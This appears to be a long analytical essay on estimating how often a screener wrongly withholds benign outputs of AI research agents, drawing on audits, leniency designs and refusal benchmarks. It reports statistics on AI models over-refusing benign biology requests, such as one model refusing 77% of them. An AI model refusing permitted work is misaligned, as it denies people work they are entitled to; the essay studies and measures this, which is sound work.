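A facility has an advantage over a hospital or a court because it can keep the full text that its screener read. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a judge may see things that never enter the data. But keeping the text doesn't help with kinds of output that the screener never releases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If none of them are released, data on other defendants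 can't show how murder defendants would have behaved. The same is true of papers on making viruses more transmissible if the facility's rule forbids releasing any of them.

### Treating agreement as the answer

De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed filling such gaps with expert judgment where experts agree. They studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, whose staff decide which calls to investigate. If past decisions suggested that the staff would almost never investigate a kind of call, the researchers recorded those calls as low-risk, as though an investigation had confirmed it. They assumed that experts are right when they consistently make the same decision.

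Treating reviewers' judgments as correct may be reasonable for a hotline, but it is a poor way to measure overcaution, because those judgments are what we want to test. If every reviewer would have withheld all 590 outputs, this method counts all 590 as hazardous and puts the false-positive rate at zero. Crude prediction classified nearly all of them as benign, so the two methods only reproduce the ends of the range we started with.

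Reviewers may also agree because they share a mistaken fear. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this possibility and say that observed data alone can't confirm that reviewers who agree are correct. Agreement is even weaker evidence if the reviewers are copies of one AI model. It is also weak if the facility keeps editing a paper until the most worried reviewer is satisfied, as happened with the report by Twist and Microsoft.

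A better use of experts is to ask them directly about the withheld cases and keep their answers separate from real outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients whose treatment prevented anyone from observing their chances of recovery. The answers are still guesses and depend on the choice of experts, but a cleared expert who reads a withheld paper can at least disagree with the screener.

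### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

When work is assigned to reviewers at random, their disagreements can be more informative than their agreements. Economists have used this idea to study judges and patent examiners. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) demonstrates it with detention before trial. Some defendants whom a strict judge would jail are assigned by chance to a lenient judge, who releases them. Their behaviour shows what similar defendants jailed by the strict judge might have done if released.

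Suppose the facility randomly assigns 5,000 of its outputs to each of two reviewers. One withholds 8% and the other 4%, and we again know how many hazardous outputs each released.

| | Withheld | Released | Hazardous among the released | Benign among the released |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict reviewer | 400 | 4,600 | 1 | 4,599 |
| Lenient reviewer | 200 | 4,800 | 4 | 4,796 |

Random assignment gave both reviewers about the same number of benign outputs. The lenient reviewer released 4,796 of them, so the strict reviewer must have received at least about that many. But the strict reviewer released only 4,599, so must have withheld at least 197 benign outputs, give or take about 20 for chance. That is 49% of everything the strict reviewer withheld. For the two reviewers together, the false-positive rate must be at least 2.1%, and at least 33% of the withheld outputs must be benign. Without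 the comparison between reviewers, both minimums would be zero.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) derives limits of this kind for any number of decision-makers. An exact figure also requires, roughly, that the hidden features that make a case risky be unrelated to how much the decision-makers differ over it. Chen and colleagues think this condition will often fail in practice. They tested both approaches on 10,459 home loan applications with simulated loan officers. Models built on the limits predicted repayment better than models built on the exact formula, even when the simulation satisfied the formula's condition.

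The difference between the reviewers can be treated as a distinct set of borderline outputs only if the strict reviewer would also have withheld everything that the lenient one did. Under this assumption, called monotonicity, 98.5% of the borderline outputs would be benign, because the lenient reviewer released 200 more outputs, of which 3 were hazardous. *Leniency Designs* (2025) calls monotonicity a strong assumption, and we can easily imagine it failing. For example, one reviewer might be a virologist who is strict about viruses and relaxed about code, and the other a cryptographer with the opposite tendencies.

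*A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) offers a weaker version of monotonicity that has to hold only among judges who share certain characteristics. Here that would mean comparing virologists with other virologists. Small violations may also do little damage. *Leniency Designs* cites work by Sigstad on courts where several judges hear the same case, which found that judges often violated monotonicity, but too mildly to bias the estimates much. The minimum of 197 doesn't depend on monotonicity.

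A closed facility would find this method hard to use for other reasons. It would normally send virus papers to virologists instead of assigning them at random. If the screener is a single AI model, there may be no second reviewer to compare it with. Almost nothing can be learned from the comparison about outputs that every reviewer withholds, which probably include the most dangerous ones. Lenient reviewers also release more hazardous outputs, 4 in the example compared with the strict reviewer's 1. Courts have lenient judges without anyone planning it, but a facility that employed a lenient reviewer to learn from the mistakes would be experimenting on the public.

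### Releasing a random few

The simplest experiment of this kind is to release some withheld outputs chosen at random. Chance then decides which outcomes stay hidden, so the missing-at-random assumption is true by design. This can work well in other fields. Random testing would have solved much of the problem with the coronavirus figures, and a bank could lend to a few applicants it would normally reject, because it can't lose much more than the loan.

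If the facility released 59 of its 590 withheld outputs at random, on average 9.5 of them would be hazardous, nearly twice as many as the screener missed among all 10,000 outputs. If the facility could tell from the outcomes which outputs were hazardous, it could estimate the benign share to within about nine percentage points. But harm from published research is so hard to trace that the facility might cause harm and still be unable to estimate that share. Cleared experts could read the same 59 outputs without releasing any of them.

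Random release is unacceptable for the most dangerous outputs. Suppose that releasing a certain paper has a 1% chance of causing an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 for a single observation, and 99 times out of 100 observers would see no epidemic and could wrongly conclude that the paper was safe.

To estimate the error rate for all withheld outputs, the facility has to give each one some chance of release. A paper released with a 10% chance can then represent ten papers like it. But a responsible facility would give the most dangerous kinds of output no chance of release, so it could not estimate their error rate this way.

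Outputs near the release threshold have roughly equal expected benefits and harms, so releasing a few of them at random does little net harm on average. The facility should still exclude any output that could cause a catastrophe, because if it underestimates the probability even slightly, the expected harm could outweigh all the benefits. A paper on a software flaw that most users have already repaired would be a better candidate for random release.

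Suppose that 200 of the 590 withheld outputs are of this safer kind, and that the facility releases 20 of them at random. If 19 prove benign, our best estimate is that 190 of the 200 are benign, although with a sample of only 20 the true number could be quite different. Any number of the other 390 could be benign, so the benign share of all the withheld outputs would be somewhere between 32% and 98%. The comparison of two reviewers gave a similar minimum, but it required the lenient reviewer to release 200 extra outputs instead of 20.

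## Auditing a sample of withheld work with cleared experts

A facility can learn about its withheld outputs without releasing any of them if cleared experts read a random sample. Unlike random release, such an audit can cover the most dangerous outputs as well as the borderline ones. But it produces opinions instead of observed outcomes, so its accuracy depends on the experts' judgment. US government offices have run similar checks on classified documents for decades, and several of those checks went wrong in ways that a closed facility could avoid.

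### From the log to a verdict

An audit needs a complete list of what the screener withheld. In 2006 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises US government secrecy, checked whether agencies had been right to remove records from the open shelves of the National Archives. *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) counted at least 25,315 withdrawn records and assessed 1,353 of them. Archives staff first reported 8,868 Air Force withdrawals to the auditors, but the Air Force's own lists came to 17,702. Some agencies had counted pages, others documents, and others the paper tabs that marked what to remove.

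A closed facility can avoid this confusion if a computer logs every output when it reaches the screener, before any decision. The log should later record the decision and the reason for it, because screeners sometimes withhold harmless work on purpose, and an auditor who didn't know the reason would think they had made a mistake. ISOO found that the CIA had withdrawn unclassified records to hide which of the records around them were sensitive. A facility might likewise withhold three harmless papers so that nobody can guess what a fourth contains.

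A computer then draws outputs at random from the log. ISOO's auditors had also planned a random selection, but when a box was missing they took the next relevant one on the shelf, because finding a particular box usually took longer than reviewing it. The missing boxes may have held different material, and nobody knows how much these substitutions changed the results. A facility with digital files has no reason to make them.

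The facility next mixes the withheld papers with released ones, perhaps 100 of each, and doesn't tell the auditors which are which, because an expert who knows that the screener withheld a paper is likely to look for the danger in it. This won't hide every paper's status, since anyone can guess that the screener withheld a paper on making a virus more transmissible. The auditors also have to work without web access so that they can't look up which papers were released.

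Each expert rates every output independently, scoring hazard and usefulness separately. Concrete questions seem to work better than general ones. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts who appraised cancer papers disagreed completely on 20% of the rating-scale items but only 8% of the multiple-choice items. So on the audit form, experts should answer whether a competent reader could carry out the method from the paper alone, and whether the same information is already public, before they give an overall verdict.

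The facility must also decide in advance what to do when experts disagree. Suppose that 84% of the withheld outputs are benign, and that each of three experts judges 90% of benign outputs and 90% of hazardous ones correctly. If they make their mistakes independently, the rule for combining their verdicts has a large effect on the result:

| Rule | Benign outputs judged benign | Hazardous outputs judged hazardous | Share of the pile judged benign |
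|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One expert decides | 90% | 90% | 77% |
| The majority of three decides | 97% | 97% | 82% |
| Hazardous if any of the three says so | 73% | 99.9% | 61% |
| Hazardous only if all three say so | 99.9% | 73% | 88% |

Giving each expert a veto may make sense when deciding what to release, because missing a dangerous output can do great harm. But it is a bad way to measure overcaution, because it leaves out more than a quarter of the false positives. The majority rule gives the most accurate estimate.

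Discussion can unintentionally turn a majority rule into a veto. In *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, three reviewers rated the strength of studies separately and then agreed on a rating. The agreed rating equalled the lowest individual one in 21 of 27 cases. The paper takes this as a sign that discussion uncovers flaws a lone reviewer would miss. That may well be right, but we would see the same pattern if the harshest reviewer usually got their way. Auditors should therefore submit their ratings before they talk, and the facility should report results from both before and after the discussion.

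### How much 100 readings can tell

Suppose for now that the experts make no mistakes, and that they find 84 benign outputs in a random sample of 100. The best estimate for the whole pile is 84%, with a 95% interval of about 75% to 91%. (If we repeated the audit many times, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share.)

An interval of 75% to 91% implies about 440 to 540 false positives, or a false-positive rate of 4.5% to 5.4%. Without an audit, we would know only that the rate was between zero and 5.9%, so the audit mainly rules out the low values.

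| Outputs read | Judged benign | 95% interval for the benign share | Resulting false-positive rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 21 | 64% to 95% | 3.9% to 5.6% |
| 50 | 42 | 71% to 93% | 4.3% to 5.5% |
| 100 | 84 | 75% to 91% | 4.5% to 5.4% |
| 200 | 168 | 78% to 89% | 4.7% to 5.3% |

Auditors have to read about four times as many outputs to halve the width of the interval. A sample of 100 would give nearly the same interval whether it came from 590 withheld outputs or 59,000, so sampling saves the most work at large facilities. (The intervals in the table are slightly too wide for 590 withheld outputs, because the calculation doesn't adjust for the sizable share that auditors have read.) A facility with only 590 withheld outputs could have experts read them all, if it were willing to show them that much dangerous material.

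### Sampling some groups more heavily

A facility can learn more from the same number of readings by dividing the withheld outputs into groups and sampling each group separately (stratified sampling). Suppose the screener marked 100 of the 590 withheld outputs as alarming and the other 490 as merely doubtful. The auditors read 50 from each group and find 10 benign outputs among the alarming ones and 48 among the doubtful ones. In total, 58% of the sample is benign, but that figure is too low for all 590 outputs, because alarming outputs make up half the sample and only about 17% of the withheld work.

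Weighting corrects this by counting each alarming output in the sample as 2 in the pile and each doubtful one as 9.8. The estimate is therefore 10 × 2 + 48 × 9.8, or about 490 benign outputs, which is 83% of the pile. The margin of error is about five percentage points, compared with seven for a simple random sample of 100, because the screener's level of alarm is a good predictor of whether an output is benign.

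ISOO's audit shows what can happen without weights. It sampled five groups of withdrawn records at very different rates:

| Group | Withdrawn | Assessed | Clearly wrong to withdraw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 8% |
| CIA, State Department files | 3,147 | 427 | 32% |
| Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 0% |
| CIA, records found online | 254 | 138 | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 134 | 134 | 100% |

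ISOO reported that 24% of the sampled withdrawals were clearly wrong and another 12% were questionable. Those figures are correct for the sample, but weighting each group by the number of records withdrawn lowers the clearly wrong share to about 12% and raises the questionable share to about 17%. *Archives audit shows 1 in 3 records improperly reclassified* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2006) applied the unweighted figures to all the withdrawn records and counted the questionable ones as improper.

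The emergency agency's 134 records distorted the result most. They made up less than 1% of the withdrawn records in these groups but 10% of the sample, and about two-fifths of all the records judged clearly wrong. ISOO failed all of them because the rules at the time forbade agencies to reclassify properly released records, even if the contents deserved protection. The agency had misapplied a rule, and some of the records may not have been false positives.

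In the audit, Air Force reviewers made better decisions about the intelligence sources they had set out to protect than about other agencies' material. A screener who knows virology may likewise be less reliable on cryptography, so it makes sense for a facility to group outputs by field and by the screener's expertise.

### When one output holds most of the value

An audit can estimate the number of false positives well and still be nearly useless for estimating the value lost. Suppose 494 of the 495 benign withheld outputs are worth one unit each and the last is worth 1,000, for a total of 1,494. A random sample of 100 of the 590 withheld outputs has only a 17% chance of including the valuable one.

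If the sample misses the one highly valuable output, the auditors find about 84 units of value, multiply by 5.9 to cover the whole pile, and report a loss of about 500. If the sample includes it, they find about 1,083 units and report a loss of about 6,400. The average over many audits would be right, but no single audit would come close to the true loss. Even if the pile held eight such outputs, a sample of 100 would miss all of them 22% of the time.

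The usual remedy is to sample in proportion to predicted value. Someone, or an AI model inside the facility, first roughly scores how valuable each withheld output might be, and outputs with higher scores are more likely to be selected. The auditors then assess the real value of each selected output and divide that value by the output's chance of selection, so an output with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times.

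The predictions don't have to be good. If the valuable output scores only six times as high as an ordinary one, a sample of 100 is certain to include it. It then counts once, at 1,000 units, and the other 99 readings give a decent estimate of the rest.

The method fails if the model badly underrates a valuable output. If it gave the breakthrough a tenth of an ordinary paper's score, the breakthrough would have less than a 2% chance of selection, and an audit that did select it would put the loss at almost 60,000. Since strange new ideas are easy to underrate, a facility should choose perhaps half of its sample by predicted value and the other half at random, so that every output has some minimum chance of selection. Deciding what each paper is worth is a separate and harder problem for the auditors.

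### Correcting for the auditors' mistakes

Auditors will sometimes misjudge an output. Epidemiologists have the same trouble when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test, and in 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a simple correction. Let p be the share of outputs that the auditors judge benign, s the share of benign outputs they judge correctly, and t the share of hazardous outputs they judge correctly. Then

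true benign share = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

If the auditors judge 84% of the sample benign and are right 90% of the time on both benign and non-benign outputs, the true benign share is 0.74 / 0.80, or 92.5%. The corrected share is higher because these auditors would judge only 90% of the outputs benign even if all of them were. At 92.5%, the pile would contain 546 benign outputs and the false-positive rate would be 5.5%.

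The correction also widens the interval, from 75–91% to about 82–100%, assuming we know exactly how accurate the auditors are. If we don't, the observed 84% could correspond to quite different true shares of benign outputs. The true share would be 99% if the auditors were strict, recognising 98% of hazardous outputs but only 85% of benign ones, and 79% if they were lenient, recognising 98% of benign outputs but only 70% of hazardous ones. The false-positive rate again varies much less, from 4.7% to 5.8%.

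The released papers in the sample partly test the auditors' accuracy. Nearly all of them are benign, so if the auditors call 10 out of 100 hazardous, they are right about 90% of the time on ordinary benign papers. They are probably less accurate on benign papers that the screener found alarming. The facility could measure accuracy on hazardous outputs only by including some whose danger nobody disputes, but those are also the easiest to recognise.

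### How far experts agree

We have little direct evidence of how accurately experts judge dual-use research, because few cases have a known answer. The next best evidence is whether experts agree with one another. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers to assess up to four real projects from a student genetic engineering competition. The projects included a fungus modified to evade cockroaches' immune systems and bacteria that make psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project.

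The experts' risk ratings for two of the projects covered four of the five points on the scale. The researchers also asked which of eight precautions each project needed, and two randomly chosen experts agreed on about 60% of them. The experts' ratings varied as much as those of 49 students who answered the same questions. Their estimates of the share of current synthetic biology with dual-use potential ranged from 3% to 100%.

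If each question had a right answer and the experts made mistakes independently, 60% agreement is what we would expect from people who are right about 72% of the time. Auditors with that accuracy would almost never judge 84% of a large sample benign, because they would recognise only about 72% of the benign outputs even if every output were benign. On the more drastic options of modifying or stopping a project, the experts agreed 81% of the time, which corresponds to being right about 89% of the time. That is close to the 90% assumed above, but it overstates the experts' accuracy somewhat, because people who nearly always say no will usually agree whether or not they are right.

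Greene and colleagues give good reasons to think that real panels would agree more. They chose borderline projects, and their experts could not discuss a project or ask its creators for more information. But an audit would face much the same difficulty, since the withheld work should include many borderline cases.

Eight experts considered a project that used insects to spread protective viruses to crops, and two would have stopped it. If the eight are typical, a random panel of three would stop the project 58% of the time if any member could veto it, and 16% of the time if the majority decided. Greene and colleagues calculate that a panel of five would have a 24% chance of including nobody who wanted to stop it.

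Disagreement between auditors is harder to correct when it follows a pattern. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers about mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the answers. The experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items. Their disagreement came from different principles, for instance about what an AI should attempt. The Rogan-Gladen formula assumes that auditors share one error rate, so it can't correct for this kind of disagreement. If half the available experts think that any paper on viral transmission is hazardous and half do not, the audit's result depends on who is on the panel. The facility should then report each group's result separately instead of averaging them.

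Auditing is also harder because institutions have not agreed on methods for deciding what to release, so auditors have no written standard to enforce. At the National Academies workshop, Jim Brase said that his national laboratory didn't have the tools or policies to make release decisions in a systematic, consistent and defensible way.

### Adding AI raters

An AI model running inside the facility could read and rate all 590 withheld outputs without exposing them to another person. Its ratings can't be trusted on their own, but experts' ratings of a small sample can be used to correct them. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed a general method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference.

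Suppose the AI labels 81% of the 590 outputs benign. Experts read a random 100 of these outputs and judge 84 benign, while the AI labeled 80 of the same 100 benign. The AI seems too strict by four percentage points, so we add four points to its overall figure and get 85%.

How much this helps depends on how often the AI and the experts disagree about individual outputs. If they disagree about 6 of the 100, the margin of error falls from about seven points to five, which would otherwise take roughly twice as many expert readings. If they disagree about 16, the margin rises to about eight, and the facility would have done better to ignore the AI. (Later versions of the method avoid this by giving less weight to an AI that proves unhelpful.)

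The AI should not be a copy of the screener. A copy would call nearly all the withheld outputs hazardous, so the estimate would depend entirely on the expert sample. Different models can also use the same scale very differently. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) had two AI judges score answers drawn from a collection of research papers. One judge gave almost every answer from one system close to 10 out of 10, while the other spread its scores between 6 and 9. The judges agreed most on the most concrete criterion, as did the human experts who appraised cancer papers.

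Prediction-powered inference adjusts the AI's ratings toward the experts' opinions, which may be wrong. It reduces the cost of an audit and the number of people who must read dangerous material, but it can't make the result more accurate than those opinions.

### What checks on government secrecy have measured

The highest published rates of overcaution come from appeals. Anyone who asks a US agency to declassify a document and is refused can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which has often overruled the agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions* gives a running total of 1,195 documents since 1996, of which the panel released 24% in full and 40% in part. According to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017), the total had passed 2,400 documents by the end of fiscal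 year 2015, and the panel had released more of the text in over 1,800 of them.

Recent results vary considerably. The figures in the table come from ISCAP (2019) and ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

| Fiscal year | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
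| 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

Even these percentages depend on whether documents or pages are counted. In 2024 the panel released 61% of the documents in full, but those documents contained only 32% of the pages.

Appealed cases are not a random sample, so we can't conclude from them that agencies wrongly classify most of their documents. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) reports that a core group of researchers and historians files most of the appeals, and they presumably pick documents they have a good chance of getting. LLRX also notes that the panel doesn't take cases in order of arrival. It decided 14 appeals in 2024 while about 1,200 were waiting. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026) announced that staff would look for cases that could set precedents, which will make future results even less typical.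 More than half of the waiting cases are there because an agency missed a deadline, so in many of them the panel has no agency decision to overrule.

The panel also judges whether a document needs protection now, often decades after someone classified it. Many of the decisions it reverses may have been right when they were made. A closed facility would find the system hard to copy anyway, because outsiders can't appeal a decision to withhold a paper they have never heard of.

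Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, have found much lower rates in samples of classified documents. CIGIE's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019) compiles the work of 13 of them. At the Defense Department, 23 of 220 documents were misclassified or over-classified, about 10%. The State Department's inspector general found 1 over-classified document in 34, and the inspector general at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) found none in 21. The Justice Department's inspector general found no signs of widespread misclassification in its sample (DOJ OIG, 2013).

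These samples are too small to rank the agencies. USAID's result of 0 out of 21 is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%, so its rate could be higher than the Defense Department's. Overall error rates are also easy to misread. About 70% of the Defense Department's documents had a discrepancy, but most were faults such as an outdated legal reference. ISOO's inspectors found errors in 34% of the 161 documents they reviewed in fiscal year 2024, most often a missing list of sources.

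The inspectors mostly checked whether officials had followed the classification rules, which can reveal that rules were misapplied but not that they were too broad. The appeals panel is more willing to question an agency's judgment, which may explain part of the gap between its results and the inspectors'. Neither figure can be used as an estimate of the benign share of an AI facility's withheld outputs. The standards differ, and a defence ministry's papers are far more likely to be sensitive than the output of agents who work on everything from enzymes to geometry.

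Lawyers have a closer statistical equivalent, called an elusion test. In a large lawsuit, each side must search its files for relevant documents, and it sets the rest aside. To check the search, lawyers can read a random sample of the documents set aside. If 10 documents in a sample of 1,000 are relevant and 100,000 were set aside, the search missed about 1,000 relevant documents.

A firm could truthfully say that 99% of what it discarded was irrelevant, but if its search had found only 2,000 relevant documents, it would have missed a third of them. In a 1985 study, David Blair and M. E. Maron examined a lawsuit with about 40,000 documents, in which the lawyers believed their searches had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. Blair and Maron sampled the documents that the searches had not retrieved and found that the true figure was about 20%.

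But an elusion test only counts relevant documents, without measuring how much each one matters. Its sample can easily miss the one letter that would decide the case, just as an audit sample can easily miss a single withheld breakthrough.

### Who does the reading, and what they can report

Auditors need access to everything in the sample. The Transportation Department's inspector general's office sampled 49 classified documents but could not check the sources of 33 because its staff lacked the necessary clearances. It found no misclassification in the other 16, but that is weak evidence about the most closely guarded documents. The State Department's own inspection had a similar gap because it left out everything marked Top Secret.

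Self-inspection has a poor record, though it needs no new readers. One part of the Transportation Department produced 206 classified documents over three years and reviewed none of them. At USAID, the officer responsible for making offices comply with security policy sat on the team that inspected them, which CIGIE calls a conflict of interest. In a message attached to the archives audit (ISOO, 2006), ISOO's director encouraged agencies to consider appointing impartial officials whose only job would be to look for inappropriate classification.

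Even if a facility lets an outside body choose the auditors and hold the random seed for the draw, incentives could still bias the auditors' ratings. Justice Department staff told their inspector general that they would classify when in doubt, and some noted that over-classifying had no consequences. Auditors who expect blame for calling a dangerous paper benign, but not for calling a benign paper dangerous, will lean the same way. It would help to tell them that their ratings are only for measurement and won't be used to release papers. If the facility later wants to release a paper they judged benign, it can order a separate review. Some auditors may lean the other way because they want a colleague's field to have the results.

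Every additional reader is a security risk. If three experts read the same 100 withheld outputs, each of them sees about 16 hazardous ones. With nine experts, each output could still have three readers while each expert saw only about five hazardous outputs, but nine people would know something dangerous instead of three. Even careful readers sometimes reveal information, as when a cryptographer posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's lattice paper. Experts should therefore read inside the facility and leave their notes there.

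The facility could also exclude the outputs it considers most dangerous. Leaving out 50 of the 590 would add 8.5 percentage points of uncertainty to the benign share and about half a point to the false-positive rate. That seems acceptable if the 50 include designs for a pandemic virus. Leaving them out would also make the estimate of lost value much less certain, because one of the 50 might be a harmless breakthrough.

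Governments have published some totals without revealing the secrets behind them. After the 2006 audit, the agencies involved agreed to tell the public whenever they withdrew records from the archives and how many, and ISOO's *FY 2006 Report of Withdrawals* (2006) breaks the withdrawals down by agency and quarter. A facility could similarly publish how many outputs its agents produced, how many it withheld or restricted, how many the auditors read, and what share they judged benign under each rule for resolving disagreements. It should also say what the totals leave out. The Energy Department's regular reports to Congress gave the number of pages of nuclear weapons information it had withdrawn, but omitted many of the records it had flagged for other agencies to review.

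Detailed totals can reveal secrets. Breaking the results down by field helps identify an overcautious screener, but if a facility reports one withheld output in lattice cryptography, intelligence services will know where to look. Combining small fields or publishing a year late would reduce this risk. Estimates of value need even more care, because rivals would infer from a sudden jump in the reported loss that the facility had found something important.

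## Testing the screen on work already known to be harmless

A facility can test its screener by running it on papers that almost everyone agrees are harmless and counting how many it stops. This gives firmer evidence than cleared experts' opinions of withheld papers. If the screener stops 50 out of 1,000, the false-positive rate for papers like these is about 5%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5%. Nobody has to read anything dangerous, and the facility can run the test before its agents have produced any outputs. The hard part is finding harmless papers that resemble what the agents will write.

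### Invented items and published papers

Experts can invent test items and put as many as they like near the line between harmless and dangerous, where a screener is most likely to make mistakes. But nobody has ever used an invented item, so researchers can use this kind of test to count mistakes but not to estimate the value lost through them.

A back-test runs the screen on published papers old enough that we know what came of them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) recounts that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A screener who saw only the venom research might think it was about a poison. If the screener withheld it, the back-test would have found a false positive and a medicine that depended on the withheld research.

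Suppose that later papers cite the 1,000 papers in a back-test 40,000 times, and that 6,000 of those citations go to the 50 papers the screener stopped. The screener stopped only 5% of the papers, but those papers received 15% of the citations. Citations are a crude measure of use, but a facility could do the same calculation with patents or prescriptions. The result is the value the screen would have blocked. The world would have lost less than that if other researchers had soon found the same things.

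We already know which papers proved most valuable, which we wouldn't in an audit, so the facility can include every heavily used paper in a field and a random sample of the rest.

### Running a back-test

The facility first fixes the version of the screening model and the rules it wants to test. It then draws papers from the fields its agents work in, going back perhaps ten years so that their uses have had time to appear.

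Next, reviewers who have no part in the screening confirm that each paper is benign. They should judge it on what people knew when it came out. Ten years without a recorded misuse isn't enough, since publishing the paper may have been reckless even if no one misused it. If the reviewers disagree about a paper, it goes into a separate group with its own rate.

The facility then disguises the papers by removing names and dates and putting the text into the format its agents use. If the screener is a person, the papers should arrive a few at a time among real outputs, so that she can't tell which are tests. The test also needs some hazardous papers, because a screener who released everything would get a perfect score on harmless papers alone. For these, the facility could use outputs it has already withheld and that its experts agree are dangerous.

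For each paper, the facility records whether the screener released, cut, restricted or withheld it. An AI screener should read each paper several times, since its decision may vary between readings.

Finally, the facility has to weight the results. Suppose that 900 of the 9,900 benign outputs in the running example are close to a dangerous subject, and that the screener is far stricter with those:

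| Benign outputs | Number | Withheld | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Close to a dangerous subject | 900 | 450 | 50% |
| Everything else | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |
| All | 9,900 | 495 | 5% |

A test using only papers close to dangerous subjects would give a rate of 50%, and a test that avoided those subjects would give 0.5%. Each figure would be correct for the papers tested. To get the overall rate of 5%, the facility has to weight each group of papers by its share of the agents' output. Published tests rarely do this, which is one reason their results differ so much.

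### Running a model over recent preprints

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, ran something like a screen over finished research. They collected 52,713 preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from the biology server bioRxiv. A filter that searched for the names of dangerous pathogens, toxins and chemicals kept 2,361 of them, or 4.5%. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then read the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent and scored each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 signs of danger, such as helping a pathogen infect new species. The researchers flagged the 232 papers (23.2%) whose average score over three runs reached 3 on at least one sign.

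If the other 1,361 papers are similar, the procedure would flag about 550 papers. A screener who withheld them all would stop about 1% of the 52,713 biology preprints, but 23% of those that name a listed agent. If nearly all of the papers that name a listed agent are benign, these are also roughly the false-positive rates.

We don't know that the flagged preprints are benign. Sharma and colleagues say they are not calling the preprints dangerous, but they had no large-scale check by human experts. Their procedure also flags a later study of how bat coronaviruses spill over into other species, which they describe as legitimate public health research. The preprints date from 2024 and 2025, so it is too early to see what most of them led to.

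The researchers did score papers that should have been harmless: 500 bioRxiv preprints that the keyword filter had excluded, and 500 random preprints from a server that mostly carries physics, mathematics and computer science. The average scores were 0.020 and 0.001, compared with 1.162 for the papers that the filter had kept. These low averages are reassuring about the model's ability to ignore irrelevant work, but they don't show how many papers it flagged. Scoring 3 points on one of the 17 criteria is enough for a paper to be flagged, so an average of 0.020 is compatible with any share of flagged papers from zero to about 11%.

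The scores also varied from run to run. GPT-4.1's agreement between runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, depending on the criterion (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Changing the model affected the scores more. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the papers kept by the filter an average score of only 0.19. A facility that replaced its screening model but kept the same threshold could have a very different false-positive rate.

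### Tests that put requests to a model

Most of the other 2026 tests gave an AI model requests instead of finished research. A request shows only what someone wants to know, so a screener who has the whole paper, including the agents' findings, has more to go on. That screener may make fewer mistakes, or may withhold harmless work because of details that no request would contain. Also, a person whose request is refused can rephrase it or try another model, which agents in a closed facility can't do. We therefore can't apply the rates from these tests to a closed facility, but we can learn which kinds of harmless work a screen tends to stop.

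*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests about designing and analysing proteins. The requests came in 47 sets of three, and those within each set differed mainly in the protein involved. In one set, the model had to design a molecule that binds to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin that the US government lists as a dangerous agent. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models for all requests, and from 0% to 91.5% for the benign requests alone, so danger explains little of the spread.

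The researchers also tested three successive versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 refused about a third of the benign requests, and version 4.7 refused 77%. All three refused every request in the most dangerous group, so the extra strictness gained nothing there. (The published interval for the 77% is 71% to 82%, but this treats five answers to the same request as separate evidence. Counting only the 47 requests gives about 63% to 86%.)

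As a check, Weidener and colleagues included 15 requests that any careful model should refuse. Three models refused them only about 1% of the time, so their near-zero refusal rates on benign requests are not a sign of good judgment. To account for this, the researchers subtract each model's refusal rate on benign requests from its rate on dual-use ones. Grok 4.20, from xAI, scored highest, refusing 82% of the dual-use requests and 3% of the benign ones.

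*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) found much less overcaution. Fifteen experts wrote 398 requests that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should always answer. The researchers put each request to 52 models ten times. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless requests, and the most cautious, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 76%. Most of the wrongly refused requests were close to dangerous subjects.

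Several models took both tests, with very different results:

| Model | Benign requests refused, RefusalBench | Benign requests refused, BioTIER |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.6 | 92% | about 2% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 21% |
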